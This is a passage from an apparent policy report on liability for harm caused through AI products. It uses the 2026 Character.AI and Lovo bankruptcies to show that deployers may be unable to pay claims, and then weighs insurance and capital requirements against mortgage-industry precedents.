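On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Its filing listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprinted CNN article. Its debts exceeded $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A developer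 that had relied on the 2023 valuation would have greatly overestimated the company's ability to pay.

Character.AI blamed its financial trouble on high development costs, and a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) also cites "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." The company's banker said lawsuits and regulatory problems had deterred bidders, and 28 potential buyers had produced only one offer, which was unusable (Rijo, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, 2026). Legal claims can therefore reduce the value of the assets available to pay them.

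Fortune (2026) reported that Character Technologies and Google disclosed no details of their January settlement with Megan Garcia and other families, and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that Garcia's case ended in October, the month of the Character.AI bankruptcy.

Anyone else with a claim over past harm is in a weaker position. A bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but not against other defendants such as Google. The company then asked to sell its assets free and clear of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer in such a sale gets the app without the old liabilities, and injured people have to seek a share of the sale money alongside the company's other creditors.

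In its November contract, then worth $10 million, the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, required a court finding that it had no liability for users' interactions with the app before the sale closed (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). When Bank of America took over Countrywide, mortgage investors gained a solvent firm to pursue, whereas a sale free and clear of claims is meant to prevent claimants from pursuing the buyer.

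The December auction raised the price. Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for certain of the company's legal claims and a license to some of its technology, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the platform bid was cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). If Disney's price is all cash, the two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's debts even before legal fees. The court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, so the terms were not yet final.

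Some injured users may never file a claim. Character.ai maintained that its 163 million users were not creditors in its bankruptcy and planned to inform them through blog posts and links in the app, not by mail (Rijo 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). A parent who had deleted the app after a child was hurt could easily miss the news.

State governments also have claims. Kentucky sued the company and its founders in January 2026, and in October a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that they had been unable to agree on safety terms with the company before it filed. Their proposed conditions for any buyer included better age checks and limits on minors' chats, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). These conditions might protect future users but would not compensate anyone already hurt.

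Character Technologies is an imperfect example of a deployer. It built its own models, its founders came from Google and returned there, and the best-known claims concerned harm to its own users. It resembles a deployer mainly because it had a much richer co-defendant. If Google paid more than its share of the settlements and had a right to reimbursement, it would now be one of the company's creditors, but the terms are undisclosed, so it is not known whether Google had that right. The case is therefore weak support for the third prediction, that many of those who promised to pay cannot do so when claims arrive together. It also involves only one company, which high costs might have ruined anyway.

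Lovo, a small company that generates synthetic voices, had far less. Its bankruptcy petition listed estimated assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788, and a judge paused a lawsuit by voice actors against it in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026)). The suit was over the use of the actors' voices in training, not over misuse, but a company with those assets could pay less than 5 percent of a $5 million claim, even though its estimated assets exceeded its estimated liabilities.

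### What insurance can add

A liability policy can pay victims, or reimburse a developer, when the deployer has run out of money. But a small deployer has little reason to buy enough cover. If the premium equaled the expected payout, a $5 million policy would cost the software firm $50,000 a year and save its owners an expected $10,000. Most of the benefit would go to the developer and the victims.

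Requiring the firm to buy the policy anyway could also restore its reason to be careful. If the insurer waived most of the premium for a firm with the $20,000 safeguard, the firm would install it. This works only if the insurer can tell who has the safeguard. According to the memo, insurers know little about AI companies' practices and may put careful and careless firms in the same price group, making the careful ones subsidize the others.

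An insurance policy may pay victims less than its stated limit. In some policies, legal costs count toward the limit, so if $500,000 of a $1 million policy goes to lawyers, only $500,000 is left for the victims. Many policies also exclude debts that a business owes only because it signed a contract, and these may include debts under an indemnity. A developer might ask to be added to the deployer's policy as an additional insured, but Fenwick warns that this offers little protection if the policy excludes AI risks.

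Such exclusions became easier to add in January 2026, when Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of US business insurance, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The Financial Times had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to exclude AI liabilities, though AIG had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. A specialist at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses from one AI provider's mistake.

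New insurance policies cover some of the gap. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering one, developed by the startup Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. It would suit a company whose customer service chatbot starts giving wrong answers. It suits misuse less well, because a model that writes a convincing letter for a swindler may be performing as expected.

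Developers have limited insurance too. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay only 7.5 percent of the $4 billion loss in the example of a shared flaw. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle large claims. A large developer may be able to do that, but a small deployer usually can't.

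### Asking deployers to prove they can pay

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require more than a lender's promise. A lender that sells them loans must generally have a net worth of at least $2.5 million plus 0.25 percent of the balance of the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans it services. It must also carry insurance against employee dishonesty and professional errors, and lenders other than banks must meet further capital and cash requirements.

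These tests reduce, but don't eliminate, the risk that a lender can't pay for the repurchases it has promised. A lender that services $1 billion of such loans needs a net worth of $5 million. The thinly capitalized lender in the earlier example, which had sold the same amount of loans, faced a bill of $20 million. A lender that has sold the right to service its loans may need even less capital, although it can still have to buy them back.

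AI developers ask small customers for much less. The sign-up checks that PIRG tested were minimal, and even Anthropic, which asked about the product, asked about its risks rather than the customer's finances. A deployer could therefore start selling a product without showing that it had any assets or insurance. Developers may require proof of insurance from larger customers in private contracts, but the published terms and sign-up tests don't show whether they do.

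Cost is one reason not to require every deployer to carry insurance. A deployer that pays a few hundred dollars a year for model access will not spend $50,000 on insurance, and a developer that insisted on it would lose the sale to a rival, much as careful mortgage lenders lost borrowers.

Developers would also struggle to set the right amount, because a deployer's fees, unlike a mortgage lender's loan balance, are a poor measure of what it might owe. For example, a voice-cloning tool with 500 subscribers may be more dangerous than an invoice checker with 50,000.

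A developer could limit the requirement to risky products, much as OpenAI already checks identities before it gives customers its more permissive cybersecurity models. For its other products, the developer could buy one policy that covers all its deployers and add the cost to the price of access. The software firm would pay a small premium with each bill. The developer would also have a reason to fix flaws that affect many deployers, because fewer claims would make the policy cheaper.
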